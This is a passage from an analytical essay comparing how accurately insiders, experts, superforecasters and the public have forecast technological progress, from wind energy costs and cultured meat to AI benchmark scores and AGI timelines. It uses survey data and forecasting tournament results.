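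On that question, the spread of the superforecasters' dates shrank by 38 percent during the tournament, while the spread of the AI experts' dates grew by 35 percent. This counts against the view that AI experts are especially prone to groupthink, but only nine of them answered, so one or two changes of mind could account for the growth. A survey after the tournament reached 23 AI experts and found a smaller gap between the two groups. The experts' median estimate was a 20 percent chance that AGI would arrive by 2070, compared with 13 percent among the superforecasters.

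The teams' written explanations contain a more direct sign of social influence. Some teams justified early dates partly by noting that other people's forecasts had recently moved earlier, and that people who had thought about timelines for a long time tended to have short ones. These were sensible things to consider, but if the other forecasters had moved partly because they noticed the same trend, the teams were counting some of the evidence twice. Hadshar also lists other people's opinions among the reasons for late dates, so the influence could work in either direction.

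If the members of a circle mostly copied each other, they would presumably know what the others thought. Caviola and Saad (2025) happened to test this in *Futures with Digital Minds*. They asked 67 people how likely it was that "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, would exist by 2040, and then asked them to guess the median answer in their own field.

| Group | Average guess at the group's median | Actual median |
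|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy (18 people) | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research (18 people) | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy and other sciences (20 people) | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasting (7 people) | 30.4% | 15% |

The AI experts thought their peers were much more sceptical than those peers really were, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). So they seem not to have all adopted a view they knew to be popular. Caviola and Saad suggest that participants may have believed they had special insight, or that social pressure keeps people from voicing early dates. If social pressure is the reason, the circle would be pushing expectations later, the opposite of what critics of San Francisco suppose.

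Another possible explanation is that people who think digital minds are likely were more willing to take the survey, in which case 32 percent could be a decent guess about the field as a whole. The sample is also tiny, and the question concerns consciousness rather than AI's capabilities. AI researchers talk about AGI timelines much more often, and may have a better idea of what their colleagues think about those.

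The heads of AI companies can easily hear each other's views, but in autumn 2026 their companies gave conflicting accounts of whether AI was speeding up their own research. In October, Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. In November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had reached its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based more on what it expected from future models than on what it had observed. METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help.

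Each company was describing its own laboratories, so they could all have been right. Still, a firm under strong pressure to repeat the industry's favourite story would probably not have reported that AI had not yet sped up its research. But the pressure may work more slowly. By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, was calling AI's help in building new AI systems a major factor in the company's recent gains.

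## Past forecasts by insiders and outsiders, from energy to early AI

Engineers in other industries also spend most of their time with each other, and many of the dates they predicted have now passed. Their forecasts can show whether people close to a technology usually expect too much of it.

### Why lists of famous errors mislead

Anecdotes often cited in this debate show leading experts greatly overestimating or underestimating progress in their own fields. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", but the first nuclear reactor started up nine years later.

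Collecting more anecdotes doesn't help, because people remember some errors more easily than others. If 100 forecasts were too early and 100 too late, and writers remember one in five of the first group but only one in twenty of the second, they will list 20 that were too early and five that were too late. Forecasters will seem four times as likely to predict too early as too late, even though they had no bias. A bold date is easy to remember because everyone can see when it passes, which may be why critics often bring up old predictions about self-driving cars and radiologists.

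Many pessimists never give a date. They say only that a technology is "a long way off", so they don't appear on lists of forecasts, whether it arrives in five years or fifty. But a vague forecast can still be overconfident. The essay *Overconfident Pessimism* argues that scientists contradict themselves if they say that technologies are very hard to predict but are sure that a particular one won't arrive for decades.

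Studies are better when they collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, record how close each forecaster was to the technology, and score everyone by the same rule, but few do all three.

### The most expert respondents were the most optimistic

The best-known comparison of more and less expert forecasters is in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, a 2002 working paper by the Austrian economist Gunther Tichy that became a journal article in 2004. It used two large Delphi surveys about technology, one German (1993) and one Austrian (1998). In the Austrian survey, 1,127 people from research, business, government and user groups answered two rounds of questions, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Technologie*. They assessed nearly 300 innovations for the following 15 years, in fields such as organic food, housing, medical technology and transport.

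Respondents who rated their own knowledge higher were more optimistic. Among the self-rated top experts, people in business were more optimistic than people in universities or government, especially about whether an innovation would be put into practice and who could profit from it. The effect was strongest for the least pioneering innovations and for organisational ones, such as new ways of running a service.

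Tichy blames the experts' involvement in their fields and says they underestimate how hard it is to realise an innovation and get people to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar view of AI researchers. Tichy's explanation would also account for why the effect was strong for organisational changes, where technical knowledge helps least.

But when Tichy wrote the paper, most of the 15 years covered by the Austrian survey still lay ahead. As with the gap between Anthropic's staff and the public, the difference alone can't show whether the top experts expected too much or the others too little.

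The self-ratings are also a problem because a confident person might rate both their own knowledge and an innovation's prospects highly, even if knowing more about a subject doesn't make people more optimistic. Tichy advises choosing panels with different levels and kinds of expertise, which seems sensible whichever group is right.

### Energy experts expected too little progress

Researchers have checked forecasts of energy costs against actual costs, and the experts' errors mostly went the other way. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares forecasts from experts and simple models for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019.

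Some of the models used Wright's law, by which a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. If the cost falls 20 percent per doubling, something that costs $100 now will cost about $51 after three doublings. Other models used a version of Moore's law, in which the cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. All of them relied only on past figures and used no engineering knowledge.

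The models' middle forecasts were closer than the experts' to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the study by one of the research centres involved. The models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges also contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. But both the experts and the models overestimated costs for five of the six technologies.

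The researchers warn against generalising from only six technologies over ten years at most. Climate policies also helped several of the six at once, so five underestimates are weaker evidence than five independent ones would be. But *Clean technology cost projections*, a more recent dataset, notes that many forecasts are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

Wind power forecasts give a better idea of how large the errors were. *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, 2016) reported the results of a 2015 survey of 163 wind experts. Their median forecast was that the cost of a unit of electricity over a project's whole life would fall by 24 to 30 percent between 2014 and 2030, depending on the type of wind farm.

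Five years later, Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021), in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, compared the forecasts with actual costs. By 2019, the cost of onshore wind had already fallen by 28 to 36 percent. The 2015 survey had also asked experts for a low estimate that costs would have only a 10 percent chance of falling below, and actual costs were already below the typical expert's answer.

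The 2015 survey included 22 "leading experts", whom the researchers picked from among the industry's most senior and knowledgeable people, according to Berkeley Lab's *Are We Understating the Potential for (and Uncertainty in) Wind Energy* (2016). If closeness to a technology makes people expect too much of it, this group should have made the least accurate forecasts.

| Type of wind farm | Fall by 2030, leading experts | Fall by 2030, other experts | Actual fall by 2019 |
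|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore | 27% | 24% | 28–36% |
| Offshore, fixed to the seabed | 35% | 29% | 28–49% |

The leading experts were more optimistic, as Tichy would have predicted, but they were also more accurate about offshore wind. For onshore wind, the most accurate forecasters had broad knowledge of the industry rather than expertise in one component, and knew more than one region. The type of organisation people worked for made no measurable difference to their accuracy. Equipment manufacturers, who might seem to have the most to gain from optimism, were more cautious than others about the next few years.

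Costs fell faster than nearly everyone expected, so the most optimistic forecasters were bound to score well. The same 22 people might have come last in an industry where costs had stalled, so this result doesn't show that optimists are better forecasters.

The experts' forecasts were wrong partly because the market changed. Governments began to award contracts by auction, often in place of fixed payments, and competition pushed prices down. Interest rates and steel prices also fell, but these explain only about five percentage points of the gap for onshore wind. The experts were wrong about the engineering too. By 2019, less than a third of the way through the forecast period, turbines had already grown almost half as much as the experts expected by 2030. Ignorance of the market seems to have made the experts too pessimistic, though people who know a technology but not its market are usually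 accused of being too optimistic.

The questionnaire may also have contributed, because it gave a default figure for the cost in 2014 and about 80 percent of the experts accepted it. Wiser and colleagues suspect that this anchored the experts' answers, so in 2020 they made respondents supply their own starting figure. They also mention possible groupthink, since wind experts may all rely on the same studies and people.

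Extending past trends would not have produced better forecasts of wind costs than the experts made. Between 2014 and 2019, the cost of onshore wind fell by 35 to 46 percent for each doubling of capacity, two to four times the long-term rate. Anyone who extended the old trend would have been about as wrong as the median expert. Some studies found that offshore costs had been rising until 2014, so extending that trend would probably have predicted further increases. The experts correctly expected offshore costs to start falling, but did not foresee how quickly they would fall. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) concludes that virtually all forecasts from around 2015 were wrong.

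Forecasts may be more accurate when experts supply what they know first-hand and the final number comes from past data. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. Engineers rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each customer needs them adapted, and the researchers then look up how quickly costs have fallen for similar technologies. When they tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83 to 100 percent of the projected cost range overlapped with actual costs.

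None of these studies surveyed the general public, so they don't show that outsiders would have done better. For onshore wind, the experts' forecasts in the 2015 survey were generally more optimistic than other published forecasts, and therefore more accurate.

### Political experts and the limits of specialist knowledge

Before he studied superforecasters, Philip Tetlock made the largest comparison of experts inside and outside their own subjects. According to a review quoted on the blog Daily Speculations, he recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He asked them how likely events were in parts of the world they specialised in and in parts they didn't. He asked, for example, whether Canada would break up, which many experts expected because they thought Quebec would secede. By 2003 they had made 82,361 forecasts.

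In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock compared the probabilities forecasters gave with how often the events happened. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than experts from other fields. Both groups beat students, so knowing something about politics helped, but the benefit levelled off quickly. Statistical models did better than any of the human groups. Experts who explained most things with one big idea did particularly badly on long-term forecasts in their own specialty.

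This is the best evidence that deep specialist knowledge can add little to a forecast. It applies less well to technology, because an engineer may have already seen next year's product, while a specialist on Canada has no such preview of next year's referendum result. The finding about big ideas is more relevant to timelines. People who expect AGI soon because of scaling, and people who expect AI to spread slowly because electricity did, each rely heavily on a single idea.

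### Cultured meat and the problem of early scores

Insiders expected too much of cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells. In *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, Dullaghan collected 273 public predictions about when it would be on sale. Where Dullaghan describes the source, most came from companies that made cultured meat and a handful from researchers. A January 2022 update counted 90 predictions that had come due. Ten were right, and the other 80 all overestimated how much cultured meat would be on sale.

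A success rate of 11 percent is very poor, and all the errors were too optimistic. But a count like this makes any group look too optimistic before the technology arrives, because the earliest predictions come due first. If ten companies predicted a product for 2016, 2018, 2020 and so on up to 2034, and it arrived in 2025, their median forecast would be exactly right. But in January 2022 only the first three dates would have passed, and all three predictions would count as too optimistic.

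The 80 wrong predictions are 29 percent of the full collection. Even in a group with no bias, up to half of the predictions could be too early, so the count doesn't prove that the industry as a whole expected too much. But dozens of specific public promises were wrong, and nobody should have planned around them.

Companies that need investors have a motive to announce early dates, so incentives may explain these errors better than social circles do. Launch dates also depend on regulators and factories, not only on laboratory results.

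People who reacted against the hype may have overcorrected. In 2022 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked a panel of forecasters about the future of cultured meat. *Rethinking the future of cultured meat* reports that two later reviewers, an economist who also makes forecasts and a biologist in the field, thought the panel had probably been too pessimistic. The panel was small, its members didn't discuss their forecasts, and a mistake with units seems to have pulled the estimates down.

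### Scores for many technologies at once

Collecting forecasts about many technologies makes it harder to choose only the cases that suit an argument. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assesses 81 predictions about land warfare in 2020, taken from works published between 1991 and 2000: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by a defence scholar, the findings of a US Army project, and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Two years before the deadline, ten senior Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, giving partial credit where it was close.

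The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Predictions about sensors, communications, computing and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti found a similar split in Richard Albright's 2002 study of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 percent of the computer and communication forecasts were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright attributed this to computers already becoming steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow.

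The score of 0.76 is not directly comparable with a much lower result that Kott and Perconti cite, because that result used a stricter rule. Fye and colleagues found in 2013 that only 14 percent of technology forecasts for 11 or more years ahead succeeded, compared with 38 to 39 percent of shorter-range ones. They counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened within 30 percent of the predicted waiting time. For example, if someone in 2000 predicted a new sensor for 2020 and it appeared in 2012, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as correct because the sensor existed by 2020, while Fye and colleagues would count it as wrong because the sensor did not appear between 2014 and 2026.

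Kott and Perconti's rule therefore hides most cases in which forecasters expected too little. A forecast counts as right if the technology comes early, and a technology nobody predicted never enters the list. They call the second problem perhaps the most serious limit of their study. A few predictions were negative, though. The defence scholar thought there would be no laser weapons on aircraft or ground vehicles, while the novelist and the magazine expected aircraft to carry lasers that could shoot down other aircraft.

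The study also doesn't compare insiders with outsiders. Kott and Perconti decided not to rank the forecasters, partly because it would be unfair to judge a novelist on accuracy. They removed qualifications such as "if research goes well" from the forecasts, so a careful forecaster and a reckless one could have the same statement.

They also report a more favorable figure, that 89 percent of the predictions pointed to areas where research was active and had made good progress. This figure is weaker evidence because both men held senior posts at the Army Research Laboratory and made that judgment themselves. Armies also fund research partly because someone has predicted that it will matter.

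### Predictions of human-level AI before deep learning

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) was for years a standard reason to think that AI experts knew no more about timelines than anyone else. Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They reported that experts contradicted each other, and that expert predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like old predictions that had already failed. The most common forecast was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away.

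Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. Katja Grace, who leads the ESPAI surveys, noticed that their data had no column for whether someone was an expert. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they had apparently used a column recording how each person reached their prediction. One of its categories, "expert authority", covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Some people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

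Armstrong then divided the predictions by the kind of person who had made them:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The people working directly on AGI gave earlier dates than the other groups. These dates come from the same MIRI collection that AI Impacts used for its argument about selection, so they aren't additional evidence for it. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The data also don't measure accuracy, since a prediction that AI will arrive within 25 years is wrong if made in 1970 but could be right if made in 2010.

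The correction doesn't affect the paper's other findings, that experts disagreed widely and that earlier experts had given similar waiting times and been wrong. These findings are a good reason to distrust the forecasters' method, which was mostly intuition, but they don't show how long AI will take. If people in every decade predict that AI is twenty years away, most of them will be wrong, but the prediction will still be right when it is made twenty years before AI arrives.

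Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom avoided the problem of scattered quotations by putting the same questions to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Their *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* gives these median answers:

| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
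|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at AGI conferences | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Members of a Greek AI association | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The most-cited AI researchers | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

The AGI group's date for a 50 percent chance was ten years earlier than the most-cited researchers' date. The direction of this gap fits the selection argument, but its size is half the roughly two decades that AI Impacts found between AGI researchers and other AI researchers. Asking everyone the same question at about the same time may have removed some of the difference. Response rates could matter too, since 65 percent of the AGI group replied but only 29 of the 100 most-cited researchers did.

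It is too early to score the 50 percent dates. The 10 percent dates have passed, but that doesn't make the forecasts wrong, because an event with a 10 percent chance of happening by 2022 usually won't have happened by then. All four groups put at least 18 years between their 10 and 50 percent dates, so even the most enthusiastic group was far from certain.

### Whether insiders err in one direction

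Across these technologies, insiders make large errors, but not consistently in one direction. Wind experts underestimated progress when researchers asked them about the cost of a product already on the market. Many cultured meat companies were too optimistic in announcing when they would sell a product that barely existed. These are the clearest cases, and they differ in what the experts were forecasting and why. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest treating a chief executive's public date for AGI differently from an AI researcher's answer to a survey.

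Tichy's finding that the most expert people are the most optimistic may well hold in other fields, since it also held for wind energy. But these experts aren't necessarily too optimistic. Moving the leading wind experts' forecasts towards those of their colleagues, to correct for enthusiasm, would have made the forecasts less accurate.

The evidence that experts are overconfident is more consistent. Wind costs fell below a level that the typical expert had given them only a 10 percent chance of reaching, and Meng and colleagues found that experts' ranges contained the true cost much less often than the models' ranges did. These studies are a reason to allow for a wider range of dates around an insider's forecast, both earlier and later, but not to assume that the forecast is too early.

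## Who has forecast AI capabilities more accurately

Enough predictions about AI have reached their target dates to compare the groups that made them. Since 2021, most groups have underestimated how well AI would do on capability tests, and AI experts have usually been less wrong than superforecasters. This is evidence against the view that insiders exaggerate, at least in forecasts a few years ahead. It is weaker evidence that they understand AI better, because AI improved quickly throughout this period and anyone who habitually expected more progress would have scored well.

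### Experts and superforecasters in the XPT

The XPT provides the fairest comparison, because experts and superforecasters answered the same questions at the same time and could win prizes for accuracy. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then joined groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round of debate, after which everyone could revise their forecasts.

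The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports scores for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025.

Four of the outcomes were AI achievements. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH, which has problems from high-school mathematics competitions; MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts. The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

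| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but they still expected too little progress. For a test score, the probability is presumably the chance of a score at least as high as the real one. Unbiased forecasters would guess too low about as often as too high, so their probabilities should average about 50 percent over many tests. Over these three tests, the experts averaged 30 percent and the superforecasters averaged 12 percent.

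Across all 38 questions, which also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology, the experts' advantage disappeared. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, with a typical score 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. They probably spent far less time on the questions than the tournament's participants, who debated them for months, so the gap may partly reflect effort.

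Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat extending the trend.

### The same lean in climate technology

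The experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, where progress was slow.

| Outcome in 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in a year | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

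The experts' median forecast for carbon capture was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. In both fields the experts tended to predict faster progress, and Tichy found the same tendency among the most expert respondents to technology surveys. This made the experts' forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

The hydrogen experts were presumably different people from the AI experts, so the AI experts may still have had better reasons for their optimism. But someone who saw only the forecasts in 2022 could not have known which group to believe. Siding with whoever expected more progress would have worked for AI but failed for hydrogen.

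Discussion with outsiders may even have made one of the experts' AI forecasts worse. Few participants in the tournament changed their minds overall, but some did about how much companies would spend on training AI. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, reports that both the experts and the superforecasters expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. A commenter who had looked up the details noted that the experts had started out much higher than the superforecasters and came down after discussion.

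That question is about 2030, so nobody can score it yet, but the forecasts imply surprisingly slow growth. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the experts expected spending to grow 5.7 to 19.5 percent a year, while Epoch AI estimated 34 to 91.4 percent. If a training run cost $60 million in 2022, the experts' highest rate would bring that to about $250 million in 2030, and Epoch AI's lowest would bring it to more than $600 million. The "experts" included many people who worked on other risks, because too few AI specialists had answered for their forecasts to be reported separately.

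### An insider who was more cautious than the superforecasters

A year before the XPT, outsiders had been slightly ahead. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters at the company Hypermind predicted the best MATH and MMLU scores a year later. Planned Obsolescence gives their forecasts:

| Test | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score in June 2022 |
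|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | about 7% | about 13% | 50% |

The superforecasters thought it extremely unlikely that any model would score above 20 percent on MATH. Steinhardt expected even less progress on that test than they did, and had the impression that most colleagues expected less still. If AI researchers had been talking each other into excessive optimism, these forecasts would probably have shown it.

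Steinhardt did much better the next time. In mid-2022 he forecast scores for July 2023, and the actual MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his predicted range and the MMLU score at the 66th. Both are close to the middle, where a well-calibrated forecaster's results often fall. The superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

Steinhardt's record may be a better sign of expertise than the XPT scores, because he changed his forecasts after a large error and the new ones were not simply too high. But he is one person, and his record covers two tests. Sarma and colleagues list both Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, as the best calibrated in the experiment. Superforecasters may therefore not represent people outside the field well.

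### What AI researchers expected

The ESPAI surveys cover more of the field than Steinhardt's contest, but their record is worse. When Scott Alexander scored the 2016 answers in Asterisk, the researchers had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the survey's results, had given reasons to hope for accurate forecasts. According to the paper, single breakthroughs are hard to foresee, but long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy had been very regular, and AI experts might be able to use similar trends.

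By the time Alexander scored the 2022 answers, AI had already reached nine of the milestones. It reached all nine earlier than the median forecast, and eight fell outside the researchers' 90 percent confidence intervals.

Grace reused the 2016 list of milestones in the 2022 survey, so AI had already reached some of them. A program beat champion poker players in 2019, for example, but the researchers surveyed expected this to happen in 2027. They may have assumed they had misunderstood the question. ChatGPT was a fairer test of their forecasts. It came out about three months after the survey and reached five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

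Alexander suspects that people choose a waiting time that sounds reasonable and give roughly the same one whenever they are asked. Someone who always says "six years" would have predicted 2022 in the first survey and 2028 in the second, six years later. If the milestone arrived in 2023, the first answer would look much more accurate than the second, even though the person reached both in the same way. The researchers' median date moved three years later between the surveys, about halfway between no change, as if they had kept to a date, and six years, as if they had kept to a waiting time.

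The researchers' largest errors were in mathematics. In 2016 they expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, and in 2022 they expected it in 2037. Todd reports a December 2024 ESPAI survey in which more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems, and by October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

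A median date of 2054 still leaves some chance of an earlier solution, so a single miss would prove little. But the solution came about 28 years early on a forecast wait of 30 years, and all nine errors from 2022 were in the same direction.

LEAP's experts were more optimistic, though their question set a lower bar. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts for LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the prize problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports a median forecast of 60 percent by 2040. Even Todd, who writes about AI and expects it to advance quickly, could be far too low about the next few years. He had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7 percent.

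Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who predicted it, in July 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt's success is weak evidence for the San Francisco Consensus, because when many people make bold predictions, someone will usually be right about any given surprise.

### How much of the error comes from the question

ESPAI answers depend so heavily on how the questions are worded that it can be hard to tell what the researchers believe. In the 2016 survey, some researchers were asked for the year in which AI would have a 50 percent chance of managing a certain image-recognition task, and they said 2020. Others were asked for the chance that AI could do it by 2026, and they also said 50 percent. These answers are consistent only if the researchers expected the chance to stay the same for those six years.

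The same group can also look too optimistic or too pessimistic depending on the version of the question. If high-level machine intelligence arrives in 2045, the 17-year answer from one half of the 2023 respondents will have been five years too early, and the 34-year answer from the other half will have been 12 years too late.

Grace and colleagues also estimated timelines indirectly. They asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it, then extended that rate of progress. The median result was 19 years. When asked directly, respondents to the same survey gave 24 years for all tasks and 93 years for all occupations.

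Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that turning survey answers into one forecast requires fitting a curve to each person's few numbers and then combining the curves. Both steps involve judgment, so two analysts could get different dates from the same survey.

In all three surveys from 2016 to 2023, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America. If San Francisco were the main source of short timelines, one might expect the reverse, although many people with Asian degrees work there.

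Question wording can't explain the largest errors. If different wording had halved the researchers' forecast for a famous mathematical result from 30 years to 15, it would still have been 13 years too late. Wording could more plausibly explain errors of two or three years, which often determine whether a group looks too bullish or too cautious.

### A bullish group's forecasts for 2025

Most ESPAI respondents have little to do with the circles where people expect AGI within a few years. Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts of 421 people much closer to those circles. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. About three quarters had worked on or studied AI, most of them for five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three quarters gave it more than a 10 percent chance of leading to an outcome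 as bad as human extinction.

If living among optimists makes people expect too much, the forecasts of this group should have been clearly too high. They weren't:

| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
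| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. OpenAI also raised its ratings of its models' risk in three areas. The respondents had given a 60 percent chance to a higher rating for cyberattacks, 65 percent for the ability to act autonomously, and only 30 percent for chemical and biological risks.

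Some of this accuracy came from lucky timing. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) notes that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced its o3 model during that time. o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent, so people who responded after the announcement had much less progress left to predict. The RE-Bench result may also be too low, because nobody had tested some of the strongest models on it.

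The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, where several respondents had reasoned more about companies than about technology. They thought companies would be reluctant to report a high score because it would suggest that a model was good at cyberattacks and attract scrutiny.

Within the group, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast higher AI scores on tests such as FrontierMath, but overall they were no more accurate than people who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance.

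Forecasting test scores is also a different skill from forecasting AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Two such people can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what they mean, in which case the results won't settle their argument.

### Todd's ranking

In October 2026, Todd compared how accurate forecasts had been over the previous 18 months, covering more groups than any of these studies. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

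Several of the forecasts come from LEAP, in which Todd took part. He was more bullish than most of the panel and still too low on the two hardest tests:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest tasks AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |

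Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. On many tests, getting from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much progress as getting from 10 to 20 percent, because both are doublings. Someone who sees a gain of two points and expects two more will forecast far too low. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

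Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months. That error is small over such short periods, but if the same ratio held for longer forecasts, AGI promised in three years might arrive in three to nine.

Todd's ranking is less reliable than the XPT scores because he chose which forecasts to compare, and the forecasters had not all answered the same questions. He also had a stake in the result, since he had published an essay in March 2025 arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Critics had said it repeated company hype. But he reports his own misses, and the LEAP forecasts can be checked against their outcomes.

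Company leaders look much worse on a different list. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what the site calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026, five had reached their deadlines, and only the one about Olympiad gold was right. Company heads made three of the four failed predictions, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

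The two results are compatible. The site, whose operators are anonymous, marks a prediction as missed once its date passes, while Todd asks how late it was. Prominent predictions are also likely to be bolder than typical ones, and those with the earliest dates reach their deadlines first, as with cultured meat. Five cases are too few to estimate anyone's success rate, but they show how easily the choice of cases can make a leader whose predictions are slightly early look usually wrong.

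The *AI 2027* scenario described faster AI progress in 2025 than occurred, but it was closer than forecasts that had AI taking three years longer to reach a FrontierMath score. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress that year went at about 65 percent of the speed in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who were grading their own work, later raised the figure to about 75 percent, at which a year of the scenario takes 16 months. Other ways of averaging the 2025 results gave figures from 58 to 84 percent.

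### Many questions with one cause

These records contain dozens of forecasts but far fewer independent tests of skill, because a better training method or a larger model tends to raise scores in mathematics, programming and computer use together. Epoch AI notes that results on its five tests are strongly correlated, perhaps because they all measure the same underlying ability. When AI progress speeds up overall, a forecaster who guessed too low on one test will probably have guessed too low on the others.

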